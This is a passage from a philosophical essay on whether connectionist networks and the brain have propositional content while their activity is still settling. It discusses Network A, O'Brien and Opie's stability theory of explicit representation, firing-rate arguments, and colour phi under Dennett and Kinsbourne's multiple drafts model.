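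This is convincing for the biases in the disc network, which only make their units more or less likely to turn on, but less so for the light unit, which changes from moment to moment and makes the bump unit respond differently to the same picture. It still has to be shown that the brain contains such a unit, and the ferret experiments do not show it. If Orlandi is right about the brain, the cortical states leading up to a percept have no propositional content, even though a Bayesian model describes their statistics correctly.

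Other philosophers set a stricter standard for inference. Paul Boghossian holds that someone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Neither unit in the disc network takes one thing to support another. Defenders of Kiefer's view can reply that this requirement threatens a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, the thinker seems to need another inference to apply it. At some point the thinker must simply move from premises to conclusion, and a well-trained weight might implement that step.

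The reply allows for inference without a separate judgement about support, but it does not show that samples are intermediate conclusions. Someone who concludes that the light comes from above accepts that hypothesis and keeps relying on it until there is a reason to stop. The disc network drops the same hypothesis a moment later without new evidence, because it must visit each alternative in proportion to its probability.

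## A network that stores many propositions in the same weights

In the room network, each weight had its own meaning, such as how strongly an oven indicates a refrigerator. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) describe a small network in which no weight has a separate meaning, and they argue that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs. Their argument is about stored beliefs, which a person has even when asleep, so it does not directly settle whether a network has a content at each moment. But if they are right, there may be no fact about which beliefs a conclusion came from, and any train of inference needs such a fact.

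### Sixteen sentences in one set of weights

Their Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It is a feed-forward network, meaning that activity passes through it once, from input to output, without settling. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual in such networks, it has 68 weights and five biases.

The input is a coded sentence. The first eight units give the animal (11000011 for dogs, 11001100 for cats, 11110000 for fish) and the other eight give a feature. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true and six false sentences by back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the output. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. In this table, a dash marks a sentence not in the training list.

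| Feature | Code | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 00001111 | True | True | – |
| Paws | 00110011 | True | True | – |
| Legs | 00111100 | True | – | False |
| Fleas | 00111111 | True | True | False |
| Scales | 00110000 | False | – | True |
| Fins | 00001100 | False | False | True |
| Gills | 00000011 | – | False | True |

The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which it had never received. Network B had the same design and was trained on the same list plus the true sentence "Fish have eggs" (11110000 11001000). Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular part of it stored the extra sentence.

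### Which belief was at work

Common sense treats beliefs as separate items. Henry might forget during a nap that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and forget nothing else. A person can also draw an inference from one belief without using another. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and common sense assumes that there is normally a fact about which he used.

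Many older models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, for example, each stored proposition has its own node with labelled links to concepts, so a modeller can delete one proposition without changing the rest. It also makes sense to ask whether a search for an answer activated a given proposition's node.

In Network A, each answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which helps to store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether one stored proposition played a causal role in an answer. They add that, according to common sense, people who believe that dogs have fur have something psychological in common. Networks A and B both store this information, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but Ramsey and colleagues find no feature common to all these networks that connectionist theory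 could describe.

Their conclusion applies only if the best theory of human memory is a network of this kind, offered as a psychological theory and not as an account of how the brain implements some other theory. In that case, they think, beliefs would turn out not to exist, just like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

The codes weaken the example. Scales, fins and gills have two 1s in their codes, while the other features in the table have four or six. A network could therefore answer all sixteen sentences with a single rule: answer "true" for dogs and cats when the feature's code has at least four 1s, and for fish when it has fewer. The same rule gives the right answers for the two new sentences about cats and for fish having eggs. Nobody has shown that Network A follows this rule. If it does, asking which of sixteen stored beliefs produced an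 answer is a mistake simply because the network learned one generalization rather than sixteen facts.

### The pattern between question and answer

The argument would bear more directly on momentary content if it also ruled out treating activity as thought. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on the activity pattern (21, 75, 73, 12). Several critics suggested that this pattern is the network's belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last for years and that a person has a great many at once, whereas a network has one pattern at a time, and has this one only while the sentence is at its input.

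That is a good reason not to identify the pattern with a standing belief, but the pattern could still be an occurrent belief, since an occurrent belief need not last long. Egan (1995) proposes this division in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. She suggests that a network's weights and learning history might explain its standing beliefs, while the current activity of its hidden units might explain the belief at work on a particular occasion. She sees no need for a single account of both, and points out that classical theories do not have one either, because no computer or brain could store a separate sentence for everything a person believes.

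The content of the hidden pattern is harder to identify. If each sentence produces its own pattern, an observer can match this one with "Dogs have fur". But only the output unit uses the pattern, and it responds to a weighted sum that is high for every sentence the network classes as true. Judged by this use, the pattern means "true", whether the sentence is about dogs with fur or fish with fins. The sentence itself was already at the input before processing began. So even over the whole episode, there is no obvious intermediate conclusion between the question and the verdict.

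### Removing one item from shared weights

Egan also finds a gap in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues infer that because no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, its representation plays no causal role. This follows only if a representation has to be a separate part to have effects. She draws an analogy with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a definite effect on the body although its chemical structure may be of no special interest to biochemistry.

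In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) claim to have a counterexample, a network in which one stored item acts while others stored in the same connections do not. According to Egan, their network is very simple, and a single representation can be added or deleted.

A network can store many propositions in the same weights. Suppose it has four input units, each with a value of 1 or −1, and an output equal to the weighted sum of the inputs. It learns that a sentence is true by adding the sentence's code to its weights, and that a sentence is false by subtracting the code.

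| Sentence | Code | Taught as | Output with all three stored | Output after removing R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1, 1, 1) | True | 4 | 4 |
| Q | (1, −1, 1, −1) | False | −4 | −4 |
| R | (1, 1, −1, −1) | True | 4 | 0 |

With all three propositions stored, the weights are (1, 3, −1, 1). Subtracting R's code leaves (0, 2, 0, 2). All four weights change, but the network loses only R, much as Henry forgets only where his keys are. R also contributed 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 to the answer about P, even though it shared every weight with P.

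A defender of the original argument can reply that these items are not really distributed, because their codes are at right angles and a change of coordinates would give each one its own weight. The items in Network A cannot be separated this way, because their codes overlap and activity passes through hidden units that do more than add up their inputs. The example refutes the general claim that items in shared weights must all act together, but it does not show that they act separately in Network A.

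It also raises a problem that remains even in the simple network. Suppose someone teaches a second network twice that (1, 1, −1, 1) is true and once that (−1, 1, 1, −1) is true. Its weights are again (1, 3, −1, 1), and it also outputs 4 for P, although nobody taught it P. The first network is repeating what it learned and the second is generalizing, but they are now identical. Which stored item produced the answer depends on their histories, and nobody could discover it by examining their present states. People ordinarily make a similar distinction between a Clouseau who has just worked out that the butler is lying and one who is reporting an old belief, but they expect the two to be in different mental states now.

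Smolensky replies to the argument by defining belief in terms of the weights. Roughly, a network believes a proposition if its weights satisfy the condition that makes it output "true" when given that proposition's code. In the small network, the condition for P is that the four weights add up to a large enough positive number. Many different sets of weights meet this condition, so Networks A and B can share the belief that dogs have fur even if their individual weights are not similar. This is a good answer to the complaint that the two networks have nothing in common, but it is less helpful in the Clouseau case. A condition on all the weights holds during every episode, whatever the network is processing, so it cannot identify which belief was active in a particular episode.

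### Patterns that recur across networks

Other replies look for shared structure in the activity of the hidden units. *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes one method, which is to freeze the weights of a trained network, present every training pattern again and record how active each hidden unit becomes. Researchers can then look for groups of inputs that produce similar activity. NETtalk, a network that learned to convert English text into speech, had one characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for vowels and another for consonants, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, but no single unit for either.

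The philosopher Nicholas Shea locates content in these clusters and their relations to one another, rather than in single activations or the units that carry them. On his view, networks with different numbers of units can share contents. Laakso and Cottrell compared the distances between patterns within each network and found that, by this measure, differently built networks trained on the same task developed strongly similar patterns.

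Clusters weaken the claim that such networks share nothing that a theory could describe. But they most clearly supply categories, such as "vowel", and a proposition also needs something the category applies to, as in "this letter is a vowel". Clusters also come from the patterns a network produces across many inputs. If content depends on clusters, a settling network may have no definite content while it passes between two of them.

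These matches also raise the earlier worry about unrestricted interpretation maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), which discusses when a description picks out variables that play a causal role in a deep network, warns that loose matching rules may allow too many claims about representation. If nothing downstream responds to a cluster, the cluster is only a statistical fact about the network.

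### Disabling the "dog" unit

A trained network may have a hidden unit that is on whenever the subject is dogs and off when it is cats. Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, argues against calling this unit the network's symbol for dogs and inferring what the network is representing from whether the unit is on. If one disables the "dog" unit, the network still tells dogs from cats with at most slightly worse performance, so other units must also help make the distinction. Some of these units match no category of interest and look like noise. If one disables the noisy units instead and keeps the apparent symbols, the network fails.

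Dennett gives no figures and names no particular network, so he is describing how such networks tend to behave, not reporting an experiment. If he is right, a list of the interpretable units that are on at some moment may be accurate, but it leaves out part of what determines the network's next state. An explanation based only on the contents of those units would miss causes that have no content of their own.

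He thinks biology gives a reason to expect this. An engineer who designs a system from the top down gives each part a job. Evolution and learning work without foresight on whatever activity is available, so only some elements end up with a role that anyone could describe. He therefore expects no direct translation between a psychological description of the system and a description of its units. The philosopher Martin Roth similarly argues that it may make sense to explain a network's behaviour by a program even if nobody can pick out the program's steps as a sequence in time.

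### Belief as a property of the whole system

In Dennett's wider theory, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent, with beliefs and desires suited to its situation, reliably predicts what it does. In one of his examples, the designer of a chess program complained of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark accurately described how the program played and was useful to its opponents. But no line of its code stated a rule to this effect, and the tendency came from many other features of the design.

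On this theory, the program holds its belief about the queen throughout the game, even while it is calculating an exchange of pawns. In that sense the whole system has many propositional contents at every instant, but none of them is what the program has worked out by that instant. The evidence for the belief is a pattern over many moves, and a few milliseconds of calculation contain too little behaviour to favour one interpretation over another. A change of mind may also have no exact time, because the theory does not require a precise boundary between the period when behaviour fits the old belief and the period when it fits the new one. Dennett takes a similar view of the timing of experience in his account of consciousness.

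Dennett does allow for states that are more like sentences. When people decide which of the sentences they hear and read to accept, they form what he calls opinions, which amount to bets that a sentence is true. He thinks only language users have opinions, whereas other animals have beliefs of a more basic kind. Network A, which sorts coded sentences into true and false, is a better model of opinion than of belief in this sense. A verdict on a sentence can also occur at a fairly definite time, so opinions are a more promising place to find conclusions that follow one another in order.

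Egan does not rely on Dennett's theory, because she accepts that common sense takes beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour. Dennett's theory does not need that assumption. If everything Clouseau says and does fits an inference from his belief about the hotel as well as it fits one from his belief about the train, Dennett can accept that there is no further fact about which belief Clouseau used, and still say that he believes the butler is lying.

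## The view that only settled activity has content

The argument about Network A concerned propositions stored in weights and left open what a network's passing activity represents. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, argue that a network's activity represents something explicitly only when it is stable. They also hold that every stable pattern in the brain is a conscious experience of whatever it represents, and that there are no other experiences. If they are right about representation, a transient state has no content, and a network cannot reach an intermediate conclusion before it settles.

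### Explicit representation

On this view, information is explicit when each item has its own physically separate object with a single content, and the system can process that object. A statement in a production system's working memory is explicit. So is a stable pattern of activity, because it has one content and its details affect other networks. Information spread across the weights, as in Network A, is only potentially explicit, meaning that the network can produce the right pattern when it receives the right input.

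O'Brien and Opie think that in a symbol-processing system, potentially explicit information has no effects until the system makes it explicit. A theory that treats the mind as such a system therefore needs many explicit but unconscious steps between a stimulus and a conscious result. In a network, by contrast, the weights that store information also control how activity changes. The room network's information that ovens go with refrigerators affects every run, even though no state of the network has to express it. An explanation of how a network gets from its input to its answer therefore does not need intermediate conclusions.

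Conclusions could still follow one another across networks. O'Brien and Opie think the brain contains hundreds or perhaps thousands of specialized networks, and that each can settle only if its input is steady enough. A stable pattern in one network therefore helps the next one settle. At any moment, some networks are stable and others are not, so the brain as a whole has many contents at once. In *Consciousness*, Opie (1998) rejects the idea that consciousness has a single content at each instant.

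### How a pattern gets its content

O'Brien (1998) argues that connectionism is committed to a resemblance theory of content. On this theory, patterns represent things by resembling them in structure, which means that the relations between the patterns match the relations between the things.

Suppose two neurons respond to three tones as follows.

| Tone | First neuron (spikes per second) | Second neuron (spikes per second) |
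|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 40 |
| Two semitones higher | 20 | 30 |
| Six semitones higher | 40 | 10 |

If we plot each pair of rates as a point, the first two points are about 14 units apart, the last two about 28, and the first and last about 42. The patterns match the tones as a set because these distances are in the same proportion as the pitch distances of two, four and six semitones.

O'Brien and Opie argue that a pattern has to exist before it can match anything. While a network is settling, its units' activity is changing rapidly, so there is "no single, physically structured object that can receive a fixed interpretation". They conclude that a settling network has no explicit content.

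The resemblance theory by itself suggests that unsettled activity can have content too. The rates (30, 20) lie halfway between the second and third patterns, so they match a tone four semitones above the lowest. A network moving from one pattern to the other might pass through this point and briefly represent that tone. Schröder (1999), in *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?*, gives a similar example of a network that classifies fruit. On its way to "strawberry", its output might correspond to something half strawberry and half apple. No such fruit exists, but the interpretation is coherent. So the argument depends on whether a changing network is ever at a point between two patterns.

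### Counting spikes

In their reply to commentators, O'Brien and Opie deny that a real network passes through a series of definite states between stable patterns. A computer simulation gives every unit a number at every step, which makes the network appear to move from point to point. A real neuron emits separate spikes, and its level of activity is the rate at which it fires. A rate has no value at an instant, because measuring it takes time. On their view, the simulation's stepwise states therefore misrepresent what a real network does before it settles.

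Suppose a neuron fires at 20, 70, 105, 130 and 145 milliseconds, and every 10 milliseconds after that. The table gives its firing rate at two moments, calculated by counting spikes in windows of different lengths that end at those moments.

| Length of window | Spikes up to 150 ms | Rate per second | Spikes up to 260 ms | Rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 ms | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
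| 20 ms | 1 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| 50 ms | 3 | 60 | 5 | 100 |
| 100 ms | 4 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

At 260 milliseconds, every window of 10 milliseconds or longer gives the same firing rate. At 150 milliseconds, while the neuron's firing is speeding up, the same windows give rates from 40 to 100, so no single number describes how active the neuron is at that moment. This supports O'Brien and Opie's complaint about simulations.

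But the shortest window gives a rate of 0 in both cases, and it would have given 500 if it had happened to include a spike. Even a neuron firing steadily has no rate at an instant. The two moments differ in that the rates from the longer windows agree in one case and disagree in the other, and agreement comes in degrees. A rising siren has no exact frequency at an instant, because frequency also takes time to measure, but listeners can still tell that its pitch has risen from the low notes to somewhere in the middle. Similarly, a network might represent over 50 milliseconds that a tone is in the middle of the range, without representing any exact pitch.

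A unit in the network can also be a group of neurons. A thousand neurons firing independently at an average of 50 spikes per second produce about 100 spikes in 2 milliseconds, typically give or take 10. The activity of a unit this size is therefore fairly definite over a very short window, even while it is changing.

The firing-rate argument shows that a network that represents things by firing rates does not have a content at every instant, so nobody can divide its activity into an endless series of momentary conclusions. A transition lasting 50 milliseconds could still have a content, but the argument shows that this content would have limited precision in time.

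### How long stability has to last

O'Brien and Opie define a stable pattern as one in which a network's neurons fire simultaneously at a constant rate. Schröder and Daniel Gilman, another commentator, object that this definition means little without a time scale, because almost any activity is constant over a short enough period and almost none is over a long enough one. O'Brien and Opie answer that the relevant scale is tens of milliseconds. This fits their claim that a network can go through many stable states per second, which they use to explain why experience seems continuous.

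This answer weakens the firing-rate argument for denying content to transitions. A neuron that fires 50 times per second produces only one or two spikes in 30 milliseconds, too few to show whether its rate is constant, so stability on this scale has to be a feature of groups of neurons. But groups of neurons also have fairly definite rates during transitions.

The time scale helps more with another of Gilman's objections, that an idle network might count as stable, and hence as conscious, because idle neurons fire at characteristic background rates. O'Brien and Opie say that neurons without input fire at random rates, which is how they explain the lack of experience in dreamless sleep. Both descriptions can be correct, because activity that is erratic over tens of milliseconds may have a steady average over several seconds.

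Schröder also points out that a brain's input hardly ever stays constant, whereas in a model one can hold the input constant and wait for the network to stop changing. When someone watches a passing car, a changing pattern might belong to a network that has not settled yet, or to one that settles quickly and keeps up with the car. A definition based only on constant firing cannot distinguish these two cases.

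### Experience on the way to a stable state

The psychologist William James compared the stream of consciousness to a bird's life of "flights and perchings". The philosopher Dan Lloyd complains that O'Brien and Opie count only the perchings, the stable states, as conscious. He asks why a brain state that changes slowly in a steady direction should not be conscious. He suggests that flights may be conscious too, but too brief for people to remember or report. Mangan, in *What's new here?*, points out that other network theories of consciousness allow experience while a network is still settling. Rumelhart and colleagues, for example, expected slow settling to produce a fuzzy experience.

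O'Brien and Opie's main answer is the firing-rate argument. If there is no pattern during the flight, the experience has nothing to consist in. They add that a rapid sequence of stable patterns could produce a continuous stream of experience, much as separate frames produce a moving picture. This may explain why people do not notice gaps, but it does not deal with Lloyd's slow drift. If a neuron's rate rises from 50 to 51 spikes per second over one second, no measurement lasting tens of milliseconds could distinguish it from a constant rate. Under the theory, such a pattern has to count as stable, so there is no sharp boundary between a flight and a perching.

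George Reeke, a researcher in biological modelling, objects to stability for a different reason. He argues that a stable signal carries no information, so networks must communicate through changing patterns. That is true of a signal that never changes, but a traffic light that stays red for 30 seconds still gives drivers information, because it could have been green. A succession of stable patterns can carry information in the same way, and this is how O'Brien and Opie describe communication between networks.

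Mangan's most serious objection is that it would be strange if unconscious networks never settled, since networks usually provide the most information once they have settled. He finds no neural, behavioural or theoretical evidence that they never settle. O'Brien and Opie can reply that whenever a network settles, its content becomes part of experience. That reply is consistent, but it repeats the claim that Mangan wants them to support.

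### Stability for whom?

Daniel Dennett and Chris Westbury argue that stability depends as much on the part of the system that samples a pattern as on the pattern itself. If a network cycles through several states and another network samples it once per cycle, the sampling network receives the same pattern every time. For example, the network discussed earlier alternates between "both A and B" and "neither A nor B", but a network that responded only to every other state would always find "both". A sampling network that sorts its inputs into broad categories might also treat many different states as the same.

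O'Brien and Opie insist that a pattern's stability and content belong to the network itself. They agree that stable patterns allow networks to communicate. But whether a pattern affects another network also depends on the connections between the two networks, which damage can break. On their view, if those connections were broken, the pattern would still have its content and the person would still have the experience.

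This reply keeps content independent of any particular reader. But suppose the sampling network uses what it receives from the cycling network to identify a tone correctly, and the animal acts on the result. O'Brien and Opie would still have to say that the cycling network never represented the tone. They could avoid this by counting repeating cycles as stable, but then stability would no longer require a constant firing rate.

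Schröder mainly objects to their notion of explicitness. An encrypted text consists of separate, well-defined symbols, yet someone without the key cannot easily recover the information in it. Following the philosopher David Kirsh, Schröder thinks information is explicit only if the system can get at it quickly. On this definition, a stable pattern that nothing can easily decode is not explicit. It also allows that a passing pattern could be explicit if another part of the brain can use it at once.

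O'Brien and Opie already say that a stable pattern occurs in a system able to process it according to its structure. They can therefore require that the brain be able to use a pattern without requiring that it actually do so. But an ability of the wider system is not an intrinsic property of the pattern. Schröder concludes that a definition of explicit representation must include what the system can do with the representations, not only what they are.

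### Content without consciousness

The theory claims that only stable patterns are explicit representations and that every stable pattern is conscious. Someone can accept the first claim, about content, and reject the second, about consciousness. Smolensky, for instance, linked consciousness to large, long-lasting stable patterns but did not think stability was sufficient for it.

The psychologist Max Velmans argues against the claim about consciousness using an experiment by J. A. Groeger. Groeger played people the sentence "She looked ___ in her new coat" in one ear and, at the same time, the word "snug" in the other, and asked them to complete the sentence with "smug" or "cosy". When "snug" was just loud enough for them to detect, they tended to choose "smug", which sounds similar. When it was too quiet to detect, they tended to choose "cosy", which has a similar meaning. Velmans concludes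 that the brain had processed the meaning of a word the person did not consciously hear.

O'Brien and Opie are sceptical about research of this kind. They think that in many listening experiments, people may have briefly noticed the unattended words and then forgotten them. That explanation fits Groeger's result less easily, because the undetectable word had a different effect from the detectable one, not just a weaker one.

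Even if Velmans is right, the consequences for content depend on what happened in the brain. If the meaning of "snug" produced a stable pattern, then a stable pattern can be unconscious, and it could still be true that only settled activity has content. If a changing pattern represented the meaning, that claim is false. The sound may instead have affected the choice through the weights, without any explicit representation of its meaning. Groeger measured which words people chose, so his results cannot show which of these happened.

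Schröder also mentions drivers who brake before they are aware of a car coming from the side. This again suggests that the brain can use information before it becomes conscious, but it does not show whether the activity that triggered the braking was stable.

### Why a simulated pattern would not count

O'Brien and Opie deny that a digital simulation of a network has stable patterns of activity. They compare a simulated stable pattern to a simulated hurricane, which is not a hurricane. The computer stores symbols that describe how active each unit is, but no physical part of it is active in that way.

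Their theory of content gives this denial some support. A neuron that fires 60 times per second fires three times as often as one that fires 20 times. A computer might store these rates as 00111100 and 00010100, but no physical property of the first string is three times as great as in the second. A rate of 64 would be 01000000, which has fewer 1s than either. If content depends on a physical resemblance between patterns and things, the stored numbers lack the relevant structure, although they describe a network that has it.

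On this view, the simulated room, cube and circuit networks had no activation patterns that could represent kitchens, cubes or currents, even after they settled. Their printouts would show only what a physical network of the same design might represent. Anyone who thinks content depends on use will find this hard to accept, because the simulation and the physical network could give the same answers for corresponding reasons. Dennett and Westbury say they are "baffled" by the denial, since a simulated machine's stability can have effects just as an actual machine's can.

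The computer scientist Drew McDermott asks about an intermediate case, a network of many small digital computers that each simulate one neuron. O'Brien and Opie's article does not quite settle it. If the computers send one another physical pulses at the appropriate rates, those pulses form a real pattern, and the theory seems to allow that pattern to have a content. Content would then depend on the physical signals between the units, whatever the units are made of. O'Brien and Opie also point out that simulations run much more slowly than real networks, but a faster computer would remove that difference without providing the missing patterns.

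### Whether the cortex needs steady activity

There is good evidence that stable activity is useful to the brain. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes stable, self-sustaining patterns as a basic means of computation in neural circuits. Working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, is a leading example. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex can keep firing after a cue disappears, and *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* reports that errors are more likely on trials when this activity is weaker.

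But neurons may not need to fire continuously to hold the information. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* describes a rival class of models in which temporary changes in the connections between neurons store the information while the neurons are quiet. O'Brien and Opie could classify information stored this way as potentially explicit. A person keeping a telephone number in mind would then have no explicit representation of it during the quiet periods.

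In vision, a pattern of neural activity can stay stable while firing rates change. Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of ten people with epilepsy while they looked at images for various lengths of time. In sensory regions, the amount of activity changed greatly, but the pattern that distinguished one image or category from another remained stable. For example, if two neurons' rates fall from 60 and 20 to 30 and 10, both have halved, but the first neuron still fires three times as often as the second. The finding supports the idea that lasting contents have lasting patterns, but counts against defining those patterns by constant firing.

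Vishne and colleagues found information about the image in frontal and parietal regions only briefly, after it appeared. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings made inside the human brain, describes a similar division. Sustained activity in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, follows the time course of visual experience, while frontal activity is mostly brief. The sustained activity fits O'Brien and Opie's account of consciousness. The brief frontal activity suggests that activity can carry information without lasting as long as the experience does, though a brief response could still be stable for tens of milliseconds.

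Steadiness also varies between brain areas. *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies* reports that when rats watched movies, areas further along the visual pathway represented the images more persistently than earlier areas did. A single standard of stability for the whole cortex would have to cover both the earlier and the later areas.

*Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* discusses two studies of brain activity in people shown a faint stimulus. When people saw the stimulus, activity was more stable over time in one study but appeared less stable in the other. One study measured stability by how much the direction of the activity pattern varied within a trial, and the other by whether a decoder trained at one moment still worked at another. In the paper's own experiment, brain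 activity became more similar from trial to trial when people saw the stimulus. Activity can therefore follow a consistent course across trials while still changing over time.

King and Wyart (2021), in *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events*, showed people about 5,000 images in rapid sequences while recording electrical activity from the scalp. They could decode each image for about a second, by which time others had appeared, so the brain carried information about several images at once. They describe the activity as travelling waves. Decoding alone does not show that the brain uses this information, but if the brain uses it as their decoder did, a moving pattern can have content, and the brain's state at one moment can represent several successive events.

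A transient state could be useful even without an attractor for the network to settle into. When an associative memory network stores too many items, some of them no longer correspond to stable states. According to *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025), the network can still come close to one of these items and slow down there before moving away. Another part of the system could retrieve the item by reading the network at the right time. If the network lingers for tens of milliseconds, O'Brien and Opie might count the pattern as stable enough to have content. They would then have to give up the requirement that the network has finished settling, because it recovers the memory while still moving toward another state.

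## Colour phi and the timing of perceptual conclusions

If only stable activity has content, a network reaches its conclusion when it settles, and an observer with good enough instruments could detect when that happens. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that conscious perception has no such moment. They rely heavily on colour phi, an illusion in which people report an event that their brains could not have represented until after it seemed to happen.

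### One spot that changes colour halfway

When two spots of light flash one after the other, a short distance apart, people usually see a single spot moving between them. This is called the phi phenomenon. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. In experiments that Kolers and Michael von Grünau published in 1976, people still saw one moving spot, but it changed colour abruptly about halfway along its path. As soon as they could after the display, they used a pointer to mark where the change had seemed to happen.

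*Dennett against Cartesian Materialism*, a student paper (Scotti, 2017), gives the timings. A red spot appears for 150 milliseconds, followed by 50 milliseconds of darkness, and then a spot of another colour appears for 150 milliseconds. The spots are four degrees of visual angle apart, or about 7 centimetres on a screen one metre from the viewer, and they start 200 milliseconds apart. If the movement seems to fill the dark interval, the colour seems to change midway through it, 175 milliseconds after the red spot appears and 25 milliseconds before the second spot does.

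Everyone in this debate agrees that the visual system must register the second spot, say a green one, before it can represent a change to green, even though the change seems to have happened before that spot appeared.

A similar illusion occurs with touch. In an example that Dennett and Kinsbourne describe, a device taps someone's arm at regular intervals of 50 to 200 milliseconds, five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm. The taps seem to travel up the arm in even steps, like a small animal hopping, and to leave the wrist from the second tap onwards. If the device stops after five taps, the person feels all five at the wrist. The first tap near the elbow comes four intervals after the second tap, so where the second tap seems to fall depends on what happens 200 to 800 milliseconds later.

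### Two histories of the same report

The brain might revise its information before the person experiences anything. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this kind of revision Stalinesque, after show trials that present false evidence to the public. Alternatively, the person might briefly experience two still spots, and the brain might replace the memory a fraction of a second later. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this Orwellian, after the ministry in *1984* that rewrites old records.

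| | Revision before experience | Revision of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original experience | A red spot moves and turns green | A still red spot, then a still green spot |
| Memory a moment later | A red spot moved and turned green | A red spot moved and turned green |
| Source of the mistake | The experience was an illusion | The memory is false |
| Report | One moving spot | One moving spot |

Reaction times seem to favour the revision of memory. Suppose people have to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect them to respond about equally fast whether or not a green spot follows. They cite no such experiment with colour phi, but they point out that conscious responses are generally almost as fast as the body allows, which leaves no time for a delay of 200 milliseconds. This suggests that people experience the red spot before the green one appears.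 But a defender of early revision can say that people start to press the button when they unconsciously detect red, and experience a moving spot later.

People cannot settle the matter by introspection, because accurately remembering illusory movement would seem the same to them as misremembering two still spots as moving. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that a complete record of the brain's activity would not settle it either. The two histories match in when the brain registers each spot, when it first represents movement, and what effects these events have. They differ only in whether the mistaken content arises before or after experience begins, which Dennett and Kinsbourne call "a difference that makes no difference".

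Scotti describes this as a verificationist argument, meaning that it treats a difference nobody could ever detect as no difference. The philosopher William Seager calls it "micro-verificationism" because it applies only to periods of a few hundred milliseconds. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept the distinction on longer time scales. They agree, for example, that someone who on Monday acquires a false memory of a woman at Sunday's party did not experience her on Sunday.

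Being undetectable can't by itself explain why the distinction fails only over short periods. Their explanation is that the brain has no single place where all its results come together. If a memory changes a day later, the change comes after the experience whichever stage of processing one takes to be the start of experience. Within 200 milliseconds, whether a change comes before or after the experience depends on which stage one chooses, and they think nothing about the brain makes one stage the right choice. That is a claim about how the brain works, so the strength of the argument depends on the evidence for it.

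### Many drafts and no final version

Dennett and Kinsbourne propose the multiple drafts model as an alternative. Specialized parts of the brain determine particular contents, such as a colour, a shape or a direction of movement, at definite times and places. Other parts can use these results directly, so no later stage has to detect the same feature again for an inner audience. But a content does not arise at the moment the person becomes aware of it, and many contents never become conscious. What people report depends on when and how the process is probed. In colour phi, a fast button press might draw on the content "red spot", while a question a second later might draw on "one spot that turned green halfway", and the model treats neither as the definitive record of the experience.

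The model also separates the time a state represents from the time when the state occurs. In 1815, news of a battle in New Orleans could reach Calcutta before news of the peace treaty signed two weeks before the battle. The commander there could still work out the order of events from the dates on the letters. The brain has no dated letters, but Dennett and Kinsbourne think it can also represent that one event came before another without representing the earlier event first.

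They suggest that the brain does this by "content-sensitive settling", a form of constraint satisfaction. They compare it to a film editor sliding an unmarked soundtrack along a film until the sounds fit the pictures. Suppose the soundtrack has bangs at 1.0, 1.7 and 3.1 seconds, and the film shows doors slamming at 3.4, 4.1 and 5.5 seconds. Moving the soundtrack by 2.4 seconds matches all three, but moving it by 3.1 seconds matches only one. The editor doesn't have to work on the scenes in story order, and can do the third before the second.

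The brain may represent that the spot moved and changed colour without producing a series of pictures of it on the way. This possibility undermines the view that the network's transient states in colour phi represent the red spot, the halfway point and the green spot in turn.

The model still allows a sequence of thoughts. In *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1993) says that most drafts have only brief effects, but that a "virtual machine" in the brain gives some of them further roles, one after another. This machine's serial character comes from successive coalitions of specialized circuits, not from the brain's fixed wiring. Any train of conclusions would then belong to the succession of coalitions rather than to the separate events in which circuits determine a colour or a direction.

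### The missing steps in the argument

In 1996 the philosopher Kathleen Akins pointed out that it is hard to see how these premises about the brain lead to such radical conclusions about consciousness. She listed six of each, and found the premises vague and speculative but not strange. The premises are that perception and thought consist of many parallel processes, that the resulting contents arise at definite times and places, that the brain needs to detect each feature only once, that the results build up into something like a narrative, that probes at different times produce different narratives, and that each narrative has its own order of events.

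The conclusions are much more surprising. Roelofs (2022), in *Dennettian Panpsychism*, quotes three of them from her list:

- The only fixed facts about the events and contents of conscious experience are facts about probes and "bindings".
- On a small time scale, revising a perception does not differ in principle from revising a memory.
- Conscious events have no determinate time of occurrence.

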